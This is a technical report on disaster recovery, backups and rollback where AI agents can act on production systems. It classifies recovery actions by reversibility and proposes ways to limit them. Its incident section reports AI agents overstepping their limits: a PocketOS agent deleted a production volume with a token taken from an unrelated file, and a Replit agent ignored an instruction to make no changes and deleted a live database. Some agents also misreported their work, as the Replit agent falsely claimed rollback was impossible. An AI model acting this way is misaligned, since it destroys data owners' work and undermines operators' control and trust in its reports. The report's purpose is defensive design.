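# Backup, disaster recovery and rollback for enterprise systems in which AI agents can start recovery and move data

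## Backup, failover and rollback, and what changes when AI agents can start them

Disaster recovery means restoring applications and data after an outage, a mistake or an attack. Companies mainly use copies of data, from which they can rebuild a system, and standby systems, which can take over while the main system is down. Since 2025, cloud providers and backup software makers have also offered AI agents for this work. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to read and change other systems over many steps. Some of these agents only investigate outages and suggest fixes, while others restart servers, change network routes or restore databases.

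Most recovery plans are older than these products, and they assume that a person decides when to act and that the backups are safe from whoever is acting. To show how agents upset these assumptions, this section starts with how a company recovers without agents.

A backup is a separate copy of data from which someone can restore an earlier state. A snapshot records a disk or database at one moment and is often stored in the same account as the system it records. A replica is a live copy that is updated as the original changes, usually within seconds. Point-in-time recovery loads a backup, then replays the database's log of changes up to a chosen second. Failover, as AWS uses the word, transfers applications to a recovery site to keep the business running, and failback returns them to the original infrastructure afterward. Rollback returns a system to an earlier recorded state, such as last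 week's version of a program. Some actions cannot be rolled back. A company cannot unsend a payment, but it can offset it with a refund, which engineers call a compensating action. An irreversible action can be neither rolled back nor offset.

A company decides how much of this to buy by setting two targets. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the maximum amount of recent data, measured in time, that it accepts losing. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest interruption it accepts. *Disaster recovery*, a guide from the infrastructure software maker HashiCorp, recommends backing up often enough to meet the RPO and practising restores to find out whether the company can meet the RTO.

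### One database, two failures

Suppose a retailer keeps its orders in a 500-gigabyte database. It takes a full backup at 02:00 every night, copies the change log to separate storage every five minutes, and runs a replica in another region that stays about two seconds behind the primary. Its RPO is five minutes and its RTO is 30 minutes.

At 09:40 the storage under the main database fails. A health check, a small test request sent every thirty seconds, also fails, and the monitoring system pages the engineer on call. The engineer restarts the database, which does not help, rules out the network, and declares a disaster at 09:55. The newsletter Simple AWS calls this phase "escalate and declare" and notes that it often comes after a few smaller fixes have failed. The engineer then cuts off the old database so that two copies cannot both accept orders, promotes the replica, points the shop at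 it and places a test order. Service is back at 10:05, after a 25-minute interruption and the loss of about two seconds of orders. That night, once the repaired machine has caught up, the team fails back to it.

The next afternoon, at 14:10:00, a clean-up script meant for a test system deletes the orders table. By 14:10:02 the replica has deleted it too. Failover would now run quickly and without any error, but it would move the shop to a database with no orders.

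That leaves the nightly backup and the log. Loading 500 gigabytes at 100 megabytes a second takes about 83 minutes. Replaying twelve hours and ten minutes of changes at ten times their original speed takes another 73. The shop waits more than two and a half hours, five times its RTO, not counting the time someone needs to notice the loss and find the second at which to stop the replay.

AWS's *Defining your DR strategy* shows a gap similar to the one in the invented example above. For an application and its database, restoring from backup typically means hours of lost data and up to a day of interruption, compared with tens of minutes for each when a synchronised database is already running in a second region. Replication speeds recovery when hardware fails, but it does not protect against a valid command that should never have run. AWS (2022) also warns that having copies of data does not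 by itself keep a business running, so a company needs both replication and backups. Most failures that agents cause will come from mistaken commands like the one at 14:10.

### What an agent is here, and what the current products do

In operations work, an agent's language model reads text about the incident and writes a next step, which a tool turns into a command. Keys or tokens determine which systems accept the command, and the systems and actions they give access to are their credential scope. A surrounding program then feeds the result back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model or something else stops it. A script repeats the same action whatever the context, but according to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, an agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and a larger server in another.

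In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) audited 22 language-model systems for operations and classified each by what it had done in evaluation rather than what its makers intended. Fourteen were copilots, which advise while a person acts, six investigated with read-only access, and two could make changes within narrow limits. The literature search ended in August 2026, the same month one of the largest commercial products gained the ability to make changes.

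That product is AWS DevOps Agent, which AWS now markets as Ops Agent. AWS previewed it in late 2025, and InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026) reported its later release to all customers. A ticket or a monitoring alert is enough to start it. It looks for a root cause in metrics, logs and recent code changes and then, according to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, proposes a plan. AWS added the ability to create or modify resources on 25 August 2026, according to the change log in its *What's new*, and leaves it off by default. AWS says the agent proposes the exact operation, the target and the steps for undoing it, and runs nothing until a person approves.

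Takayama (2026) tested this within days in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. The ready-made role for the agent permits, at most, almost everything in an account apart from identity and credential services. For each approved action, the agent receives temporary credentials that cover only that operation and resource, and AWS keeps a list of the operations it supports. Takayama broke a database connection by deleting a firewall rule and asked the agent to carry out its own repair plan, but the system blocked the repair because it was not on the list. A second repair, for a missing network route, went through after one click on Approve. People must still delete servers, storage buckets or tables themselves, because the agent refuses to do so even with the operator's approval.

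Microsoft's counterpart, Azure SRE Agent (for "site reliability engineering"), starts with read access only. With further permissions, it can run any command that an engineer could type into Azure's command-line tool, except deletes, for which it sends the user to the web portal. In Review mode, the agent waits for a person to approve other changes, and in Autonomous mode it makes them and reports afterwards. Microsoft's *Run Modes* lists Review as the default for a new agent but Autonomous as the default for an incident response plan, even though it recommends Review for production incidents. A team that grants write permissions, creates a plan and keeps the plan's default mode has therefore let the agent act on production without approval. In August 2026, Sanchit Mehta, an engineering manager at Microsoft, described a stricter boundary than the product's settings require, in which reads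 run freely, every change waits for approval and deletes do not run at all.

How much waiting for approval achieves depends on the person who approves. In a demonstration Microsoft published, the agent offered three possible repairs for a database outage. The fastest was to open the database server to public network access, which the accompanying table marked as suitable for quick restores outside production. The human approved it because it was fast. This was only a demonstration, but people handling an outage at 4 a.m. will probably choose similarly.

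Backup makers have taken a different approach. Cohesity's RecoveryAgent mostly runs prepared workflows. A "blueprint" specifies what to restore, in which order and with which malware scans, and teams rehearse it outside production. The AI helps people write and edit the blueprint, according to Help Net Security's *Cohesity RecoveryAgent automates time-consuming and manual tasks*. Customers can add manual approval steps wherever they want a person to have a say during the run. Veeam's *What Is Agentic AI Recovery?* describes an agent that does more itself. It works out the order of recovery and picks safe restore points, and once a person approves the plan, it executes the plan, checks the result and adjusts if a step fails. The article describes a kind of system more than a product on sale. Veeam's own connection for outside agents so far offers only read-only insight, with controlled actions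 planned.

Other suppliers, rather than provide an agent, let the customer's existing one connect to their backup system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Google Cloud's *Use the Backup and DR local MCP server to enable backup operations* sets out three access levels. The default is read-only, the middle level allows restoring backups and modifying backup plans, and the top level allows deleting backups and the vaults that hold them. Druva's server can change settings but cannot delete backup data. Whether anyone sees an approval prompt depends on the connected agent, and Druva tells customers not to rely on one. Customers who connect an agent this way therefore become responsible, perhaps without noticing, for deciding whether to require approval, a decision that AWS and Microsoft build into their own agents.

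### Assumptions that agents weaken

The engineer in the retailer's first outage spent fifteen minutes deciding that it was a disaster. Under the conventional default, recorded in a compliance checklist from iCompaas, failover starts only after someone has confirmed the situation and triggered it manually. Many firms automated failover long before language models, but they used triggers written in advance, such as three failed health checks in a row. An agent decides by interpreting evidence, so nobody can list beforehand what will trigger failover. Requiring a person's approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In Microsoft's worked example, an agent acknowledges a 3:47 a.m. alert, studies two hours of memory readings, recalls that a restart fixed a similar incident, and posts a recommendation with two buttons. The engineer who presses one is judging the agent's summary rather than the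 system itself. In one pipeline that AWS has published, which runs from alarm to deployed fix, the only human step is approving a code change.

Agents also act faster than engineers, which leaves people less time to notice a mistake. Microsoft complains that after five minutes of investigation, an engineer spends another ten finding the right page of the portal and clicking through confirmations. But during those ten minutes the engineer may also notice that the server name is wrong. Mehta writes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single incident and change its plan between any two of them. Two hundred calls in half an hour, for example, would be one every nine seconds. Many services offer soft delete, which hides data at once but destroys it only after a waiting period, called the undo window. The window is useful only if it is longer than the detection time, which is the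 interval between the start of the damage and its discovery. People who chose their windows with one mistaken command in mind may need to reconsider them for agents, because the mistake could be the first in a long chain of commands.

Experienced operators also tell production from staging, the rehearsal copy of a system, partly by habit, using cues such as a familiar server name, a coloured prompt or a colleague across the desk. An agent has only the text it is given and the access its credentials give it. Azure SRE Agent checks the subscription identifier in each command before running it, but it checks only the format, so the identifier of the wrong subscription would also pass. Microsoft's advice on limiting the agent's access helps more. It suggests starting with access to a single resource and reserving access to a whole subscription for development and testing.

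An agent may handle retries differently from a script. When a restore request times out, the sender cannot tell whether it arrived. A script sends the identical request again, ideally with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiver recognise and ignore a repeat. An agent that plans afresh may pick another backup, another name for the restored database or another tool. The receiver then treats the request as new, and the company ends up with two databases that both look like the recovered one. Agents can also depart from a set procedure. Mehta reports that Microsoft's agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent matched the situation to a case in its memory in which shutting down had been safe, and shut the machine down. A script that required all five checks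 to pass would have stopped at the fourth.

The last assumption, that recovery tools only help, was never true. A restore onto the wrong disk overwrites good data, and a needless failover can lose writes that had not yet reached the replica. Earlier designers did not trust everybody, either. AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* recommends copying backups into a separate account partly to protect against insiders and stolen accounts. AI agents are a new kind of participant because they use these tools routinely, with valid credentials and no ill intent, and their actions, as Zhao and colleagues put it, "add another possible failure path". Products that connect agents to recovery tools are already on sale. Druva's *AI Resilience* promotes the company's server for use by operations agents such as Azure SRE Agent, which would give one agent access to both the production system and its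 backups.

### The agent as cause and as rescuer

In a recovery, an agent may therefore have caused the damage, as in the deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, or it may be carrying out the repair. Suppliers tend to sell for one of these roles at a time. Rubrik (2025) introduced Agent Rewind to trace what agents changed and return the data to an earlier point, whereas Cohesity and Veeam write mainly about agents helping with recovery from ransomware and outages.

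A design has to cover both roles, because the same agent can hold both within an hour. The Azure agent that shut down the virtual machine was meant to keep systems healthy. If the shutdown had set off an alert, that same agent could have been assigned to investigate under an incident plan, while still relying on the memory that had misled it. Veeam accordingly includes an agent's memory, identities and permissions in what a company must be able to restore to a known clean state.

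The two roles also call for conflicting levels of access. To repair the retailer's orders table, an agent needs to read the backups and write to production, and broader access lets it end more kinds of outage without waking anyone. But broader access also lets a mistaken agent destroy more, so the company wants to grant as little as possible and keep at least one copy of the data where the agent can't reach it.

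## Cases in which agents deleted data and backups

In February and April 2026, AI agents deleted the production databases of two small organisations, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. Neither had a recent backup that was safe from the deletion. Both recovered their data because their hosting companies held copies that the organisations could not see.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its database on a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, a cloud hosting company. The founder's account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the following sequence of events.

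An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, using a token it found in a file unrelated to the task. It sent a single deletion request to Railway's API, which carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and by Crane's count the deletion took nine seconds.

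When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of a mistake even if the explanation is wrong. The one rule about destructive commands that the agent quoted was also narrower than Crane suggests. It concerned git, the version control program, and did not mention deleting disks at a hosting company.

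The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane posted about it on Saturday 25 April, writing "yesterday afternoon", but later accounts give different dates. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026, for ABC News) calls Sunday the day after the incident, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, wrote on Monday of an incident "we saw yesterday". The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, but 30 hours was the time between the deletion and Crane's post, and PocketOS was running again on old data by then.

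Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's permissions can be limited. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it permits everything. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that customers can limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment. Crane's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway had not made it obvious which kind to pick.

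Abdelwahab and Crane can both be right. The limits Abdelwahab lists mostly restrict where a token works, whereas Crane wanted to limit what it can do. Confining the token to staging would have prevented this deletion. But a token for managing production domains has to work in production, and Abdelwahab describes nothing that would keep it from also deleting a volume there. Only a separate login scheme for outside apps offers finer permissions.

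Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on what happened to the backups. Crane found them gone and pointed to the warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". If so, what Railway called backups were snapshots on the same disk as the data. Abdelwahab writes that the old API call set off a cascading delete, which also removes records that depend on the deleted one, and that this made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway also keeps offsite disaster backups, whether or not the customer has configured any. Abdelwahab does not say which copy the recovered data came from. Whether the backups were deleted or only hidden made little difference to Crane that weekend, since a customer cannot use a hidden backup until someone at the hosting company intervenes.

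That took about two days. Crane complained publicly to Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion and says Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". Thirty hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether the data was recoverable. Meanwhile, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe, the payment processor, kept billing customers who had signed up during those three months, although the restored database had no accounts for them.

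Cooper and Crane spoke directly on Sunday, and both told Leib or the public that the data was back within 30 minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. The restore therefore took up only a small part of the two-day interruption, most of which was probably spent reaching someone who knew the copies existed and could use them.

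Another Railway customer had made the same API call eleven days earlier. antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, described trying to fix a database with two conflicting volumes and deleting the one that held the production data. The post mentions no AI agent. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions in the dashboard. Railway's staff therefore knew before the PocketOS deletion that the API lacked this protection. The employee did not mention disaster backups, so either they did not cover this volume or support staff did not think to offer them.

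Railway fixed this within days. According to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), volumes deleted through the API now also stay recoverable for 48 hours, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays deleting their backups too. This soft delete would have let PocketOS recover its data, because Crane noticed the loss within minutes. But if an agent deletes a rarely used volume at 17:00 on a Friday, the recovery window closes at 17:00 on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

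The change also doesn't cover wiping, which empties a volume without deleting it. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported accidentally replacing a database volume on 7 May. The reply on Railway's forum offered the 48-hour window for a deleted volume but not for a wiped one, and said that customers must switch on backups themselves. In early December 2026, Railway's *Backups* still said that wiping a volume deletes all backups.

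### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) describes the deletion of the production database at DataTalks.Club, which runs online data courses. The agent used access that the owner had given it, and the owner was watching. The deletion depended on how Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure according to written descriptions, uses its state file, a record of what exists. Terraform treats anything missing from the file as not yet built, and its destroy command removes everything the file lists.

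Grigorev wanted to move a second project's website to AWS and add it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, advised keeping the two separate, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. With separate setups, each project would have had its own state file, and a destroy command run on the new website's setup could not have removed the course platform.

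At about 22:00 on Thursday 26 February, Grigorev let the agent run Terraform from a new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to identify and delete only the duplicates, and went to fetch the Terraform folder from the old computer.

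The agent unpacked that folder and replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev did not notice. The agent then said it could not finish the clean-up as planned and would run the destroy command instead, because Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. This would have made sense with the state file in use an hour earlier, but the older file was now in place, so Terraform removed the database, the private network, the load balancers and the servers.

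Approval did not prevent the deletion, because Grigorev had read the agent's reasoning, found it logical and let it continue. Checking the list of affected resources might have prevented it, since he had caught the first mistake an hour earlier by reading such a list. Terraform normally prints what it will remove and waits for confirmation, but Grigorev's timeline mentions an auto-approve command, which skips that step.

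AWS's database service had taken a snapshot every night at 02:00, but the snapshots were gone too. The event log still listed the latest one, but the entry did not lead to a snapshot. AWS support later confirmed that the request was to delete the database and all of its snapshots. Grigorev had assumed that the snapshots would outlast the database, and admits never having tested a restore from start to finish.

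Grigorev opened a support ticket and, at around midnight, upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his AWS bill and promises a one-hour response when production is down. Support answered in about 40 minutes and said it had found a snapshot on AWS's side that he couldn't see in his console. After a call lasting up to an hour, the support engineer passed the case to an internal team. While he waited, Grigorev rebuilt the network and servers fairly quickly with Terraform. AWS made the snapshot available at about 22:00 on Friday, roughly 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers.

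Grigorev writes that AWS restored everything. But the last nightly snapshot was about 21 hours old when the database disappeared, so if AWS restored that one, students may have lost a day of submissions. If AWS had found nothing, he would have lost two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. He was already planning how to continue the current course without them.

While waiting, Grigorev moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection, created backups that Terraform does not manage, and set up a daily test restore. He points out that anyone with the right access can still turn off deletion protection from the command line. He no longer lets the agent run Terraform. It can help generate a plan, but he reads the plan and types the commands.

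### Replit, a television edit and some personal files

An earlier case, in July 2025, involved Replit, a service on which people build apps by instructing an agent. Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out, had told the agent to make no further changes. By Lemkin's account on X, it then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked. A user who believed the agent would not have tried, so after a deletion people should look for surviving copies themselves rather than ask the agent that caused the loss. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

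The next case may not have involved an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that a production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to a server and that the agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeated the claim in English, citing the newspaper's unnamed sources. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and denied the claim. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup. TV4 has not explained how the backup failed.

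Nobody disputes that the edit disappeared about five weeks before the scheduled premiere on 22 November, or that TV4 moved the launch to 2027 (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*). The raw footage survived, so the editors can edit the series again, but this is slower than a restore and will not reproduce the same edit.

Similar accidents have continued on personal computers. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a case from 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude had been asked to renumber pages, but it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Baude was able to recover the files from their version history in Dropbox, a file storage service, because the agent could not reach that history.

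Cross also reports a case from September in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, despite instructions to change only a test copy. A Windows directory junction, a link that makes one folder appear inside another, connected the copy to the real files. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that in August an agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

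### Amazon's outages and what Amazon disputes

The most disputed case is at Amazon, the largest company involved. The Financial Times, citing unnamed Amazon employees, reported that the company's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage of one AWS service in December 2025. Kiro had reportedly chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* adds that two people normally had to sign off on Kiro's changes, but Kiro had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

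Amazon answered in February 2026 that the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption and calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

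In both accounts, someone had more access than intended. The accounts differ on whether to call the result an AI failure, which matters more to Amazon's reputation than to the design of a recovery system. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for access to production, which would also help against human carelessness. Amazon says the event did not affect storage or database services, so this is a case of an agent reportedly deleting a running environment rather than irreplaceable data. A 13-hour outage would still far exceed most recovery time objectives for an important system.

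A second dispute concerns outages of Amazon's shopping site and app in early 2026. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that someone removed the reference before the meeting where managers were to discuss it. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was an engineering team's error, which Amazon's systems had allowed to spread further than it should have. The published accounts of these outages describe faulty changes, which engineers can usually roll back, rather than deleted data or backups.

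### Causes compared

These cases cannot be used to estimate how often agents delete data, because people published them for their dramatic losses and nobody has counted the sessions in which an agent with similar access did no harm. Most come from individuals or small companies, who could describe their mistakes publicly without legal approval. Large companies may have fewer such losses because they limit access better, or they may publish fewer of them. The cases are more useful for identifying which weaknesses combine to turn one mistaken command into a long interruption.

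The table leaves out the personal files and Amazon's shopping outages. "Unknown" means that the published accounts do not settle the point.

| Cause | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club | Replit | Television edit | Amazon, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess credential scope | Yes: a token for managing domains could delete volumes | Yes: the agent could destroy all of production | Yes: the agent could change the live database | Disputed: TV4 denies that an agent was involved | Yes: both accounts describe access that was too broad |
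| Backups sharing the fate of the data | Yes, as far as the customer could see; hidden copies survived | Yes: snapshots went with the database; AWS found a hidden copy | No: the rollback worked | Unknown: the backup failed, but TV4 has not explained how | No loss of data reported |
| Deletion without delay | Yes: the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard | Yes | Yes, but a rollback could reverse it | Unknown | Unknown |
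| Wrong picture of the environment | Yes: the agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging | Yes: the old state file listed production | Yes: the agent wrongly reported that rollback was impossible | Unknown | Unknown |
| Untested restore | Probably: Railway could not confirm for 30 hours that recovery was possible | Yes: the owner had not tested the whole process | Probably: Lemkin learned that rollback worked only by trying it | Probably: the backup failed when the company needed it | Unknown |

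## Deciding which actions an agent may start

Crane created the token in the PocketOS case to manage web domains and did not expect that it could also delete a disk. A company can discover such powers beforehand by listing every action that an agent's tools and credentials permit, including those its job does not require. It can then sort the actions by whether someone could undo them, and for how long, before deciding who may start each one.

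### Listing the actions

The list of an agent's possible actions has to come from its permissions, because a job description leaves out what the agent could do by mistake. An agent with a general command line can do everything its account can do, which may be thousands of operations, too many for anyone to sort carefully. Zhao and colleagues recommend separate tools that each declare their inputs, the identity they run under, their time limit, their cost and their kind of side effect.

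For every action that changes something, the list should give the exact command that undoes it, how long after the action that command still works, what it fails to restore and who can run it without relying on the agent. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and its move commands destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, the agent looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that repair may need people or systems that do not share the agent's mistaken understanding of what happened.

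### Five classes of action

A read-only action, such as querying a log, doesn't change systems, but it can expose secrets if the agent can also send what it reads elsewhere. A reversible action can be undone exactly, for example by restoring an old network route. A compensable action has no exact undo, but another action, such as a refund, can make up for it, usually with a fee or some lost work.

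Some actions cannot be undone once they take effect, but a system can prepare them and hold them until someone approves them. An email can wait in an outbox, and an export in a staging folder. The research system Atomix holds some tool calls this way and releases them later. An action is irreversible if nobody can hold it, undo it or make up for it.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, define similar classes formally, without the one for held actions. They treat an action *a* as a function, exec(*a*), that turns one state of the outside world into another. The action is reversible if there is an inverse action *a*⁻¹ such that

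exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

An action *a* has an exact inverse *a*⁻¹ if running *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world exactly as it was. Creating an empty test database and then deleting it meets this definition, but deleting a full database and then creating one does not, because the new one is empty. An action without an exact inverse is "compensable" if some further action makes the result acceptable, and irreversible if none does or if the cost is prohibitive.

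Two of their labels can mislead. They call read-only actions "idempotent", but engineers normally use that word for any action that has the same effect whether it runs once or twice. Deleting a volume is idempotent in that sense, so a company that copied the word from a tool's documentation could put deleting a volume in the same category as reading a log. They also list a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction, but Vanlightly points out that the wrong recipient cannot unread it. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong maintenance time, but not if it contained a customer list.

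Zhai and colleagues use these definitions to show that when an agent has to change course, no planner can avoid having to compensate for a compensable action that turned out to be wrong. If the action was irreversible, no planner can fully deliver what the user now wants. This result follows largely from the definitions, but it is useful in practice. A better model cannot reduce these consequences after the action, so the company has to change the tools, for example by adding undo commands or moving irreversible steps to the end. Railway did this when it extended its recovery window to deletions made through the API.

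Another experiment tested how far back an agent should go when a user changes a request partway through. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, returning to the point just before the first conflicting action gave results about as good as starting again, which discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps.

### Looking for the undo before acting

In operations, an action's inverse often exists only under certain conditions, which that definition does not account for. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that checks whether those conditions hold before it lets an agent's request through.

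A person first writes down how to reverse each tool that changes something, using five tiers. The first tier is for exact inverses, the second for inverses that work only while some condition holds, and the third for compensation with a loss. The fourth covers actions that use something up for good and the fifth covers effects outside the system, and both score zero. When the agent proposes a change, the gate reads the current state and works backwards through the proposed calls to assemble a sequence that would undo them. Each step of that sequence gets a score between 0 and 1, and the whole sequence π gets the score of its weakest step *u*:

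φ(π) = min φ(*u*)

Suppose an agent plans to take a snapshot, fail over to a replica and delete the old volume. The snapshot has an exact inverse and scores 1. For failover, the person who maintains the list is 95% confident in the compensation and estimates the loss at 10%, which gives 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The deletion has no undo window and scores 0, so the whole plan scores 0 and the gate blocks it. Without the deletion, the plan scores 0.855 and passes the threshold of 0.80. If the estimated loss from failover were 20%, the shorter plan would score 0.76 and the gate would block it too.

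So the outcome depends on numbers that someone has to choose. In a set of logged decisions, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 cut the share of airline decisions with an acceptable option from 100% to 36.6%, but did not change the retail decisions. Taking the minimum also does not account for accumulation, so ten failovers in a row score the same as one.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six fairly small models. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. They rose by 0.11 to 0.18 points for four models on airline tasks and fell by as much as 0.24 on retail tasks, where the gate often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may have been entitled to. In another test, a version that refused almost every change gained 0.087 points, against 0.080 for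 the full version, so even the airline gains are hard to attribute to the search for an undo. The scores also measured completed tasks, not prevented harm, and the gate never ran the undo sequences to see if they worked. A recovery team can still borrow the method of writing down the undo first and judging a plan by its weakest step, but the experiment gives little reason to expect fewer accidents from it.

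The formal definition also omits time limits. In *NaSh*, Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) propose a command shell that takes instructions in ordinary language and helps users recover from a model's errors. It would save the old version of every local file a command changes, so that a user could undo one command much later while keeping the effects of others. For outside services, they propose that every interface offer an "undo" call for each "do" call, and that each response include an "undo context" with the conditions for using it, such as a deadline. A service that calls others would combine their conditions and pass on the earliest deadline. For example, if an agent removes a test system by deleting a volume recoverable for 48 hours and an address record recoverable for one, the response would give it one hour to undo the whole job.

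This would have shown the difference between Railway's dashboard and its API to any customer who deleted something through both. But the response arrives after the action, so undo conditions included in it come too late to help anyone decide whether to act, though a monitoring system can use them to warn people before the undo window closes. To inform that decision, the tool's description has to state the conditions in advance, as Zhao and colleagues suggest for operational tools.

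### Twelve recovery actions

The table applies the classes to a company like the retailer with the 500-gigabyte database. The last column is a starting point, and a bank would probably be stricter.

| Action | Usual class | How to undo it, and until when | Who may start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and metrics | Read-only | Nothing to undo | Agent |
| Take a snapshot | Reversible | Delete it or let it expire | Agent, up to a set number |
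| Restore to a new instance | Reversible | Delete the new instance, until applications start writing to it | Agent, within a spending limit |
| Change a network route | Reversible | Put back the old route, if the agent recorded it | Agent, for listed routes |
| Restart a server | Reversible at a cost | Users repeat the requests that failed | Agent, once per incident |
| Fail over to a replica | Reversible at a cost | Fail back later; writes that had not reached the replica may be lost | Agent, if the replica's delay is within the RPO; otherwise the on-call engineer |
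| Restore in place | Irreversible without a fresh snapshot | Return to a snapshot from just before the restore, while it exists | On-call engineer |
| Shorten backup retention | Reversible for a few hours | Reset the period before the next clean-up | Backup administrator |
| Delete a volume | Reversible during the undo window, if there is one | Recover it within the window | On-call engineer |
| Email customers | Held until approved | Cancel before sending; afterwards, send a correction | Agent drafts; a person sends |
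| Export data to a third party | Held until approved | Delete the staged file before delivery; afterwards, nothing | Agent prepares; the data's owner releases |
| Destroy an encryption key | Irreversible | Cancel during a waiting period, if there is one | Two people, never an agent |

Shortening a retention period deletes older backups, which is easy to miss because it looks like a change of settings. If someone cuts the period from 30 days to three at 17:00 and the clean-up runs at 02:00, they have nine hours to reverse the change. After that, resetting the period to 30 days does not bring back the older copies. Destroying an encryption key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable, including backups in other regions, even though it deletes no data.

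### How context changes the class

Restoring in place overwrites the live database with an earlier state, which erases every write made after the restore point. In the retailer's second outage, a script deleted the orders table at 14:10:00. If the shop had kept recording payments and new accounts in other tables at 12 records a minute, it would have had 600 new records by 15:00. An agent that then restored the whole database in place to its state at 14:09:59 would have recovered the orders but erased those 600 records, including some for customers whose cards the shop had already charged. The same restore at 14:11 would have erased about 12 records.

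Taking a snapshot immediately before the restore lets the team undo the restore and return to the damaged database with the 600 records still in it. The company can build this into the tool, so that a restore in place does not start until a snapshot has finished. This is better than instructing the agent to take the snapshot first, since it may skip the instruction.

Even the actions in the table that look harmless can do damage. If a system keeps only the seven latest snapshots and an agent takes seven snapshots of a damaged database, the system deletes every good one. If an agent restores a database and its application to a new instance, the application may run its scheduled jobs and send old reminders or charge customers twice. Moving a file is normally easy to reverse, but in the Gemini case it was not, because the destination did not exist.

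The amount of data lost in a failover depends on how far behind the replica is. The retailer loses two seconds of orders if the replica is two seconds behind, but 40 minutes of orders, eight times the RPO, if replication stalled 40 minutes ago. A fixed entry in a table cannot account for this delay, so the system that enforces the rules has to measure it when the agent requests a failover. The second tier in POLAR is for this kind of check.

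### Credentials that match the classes

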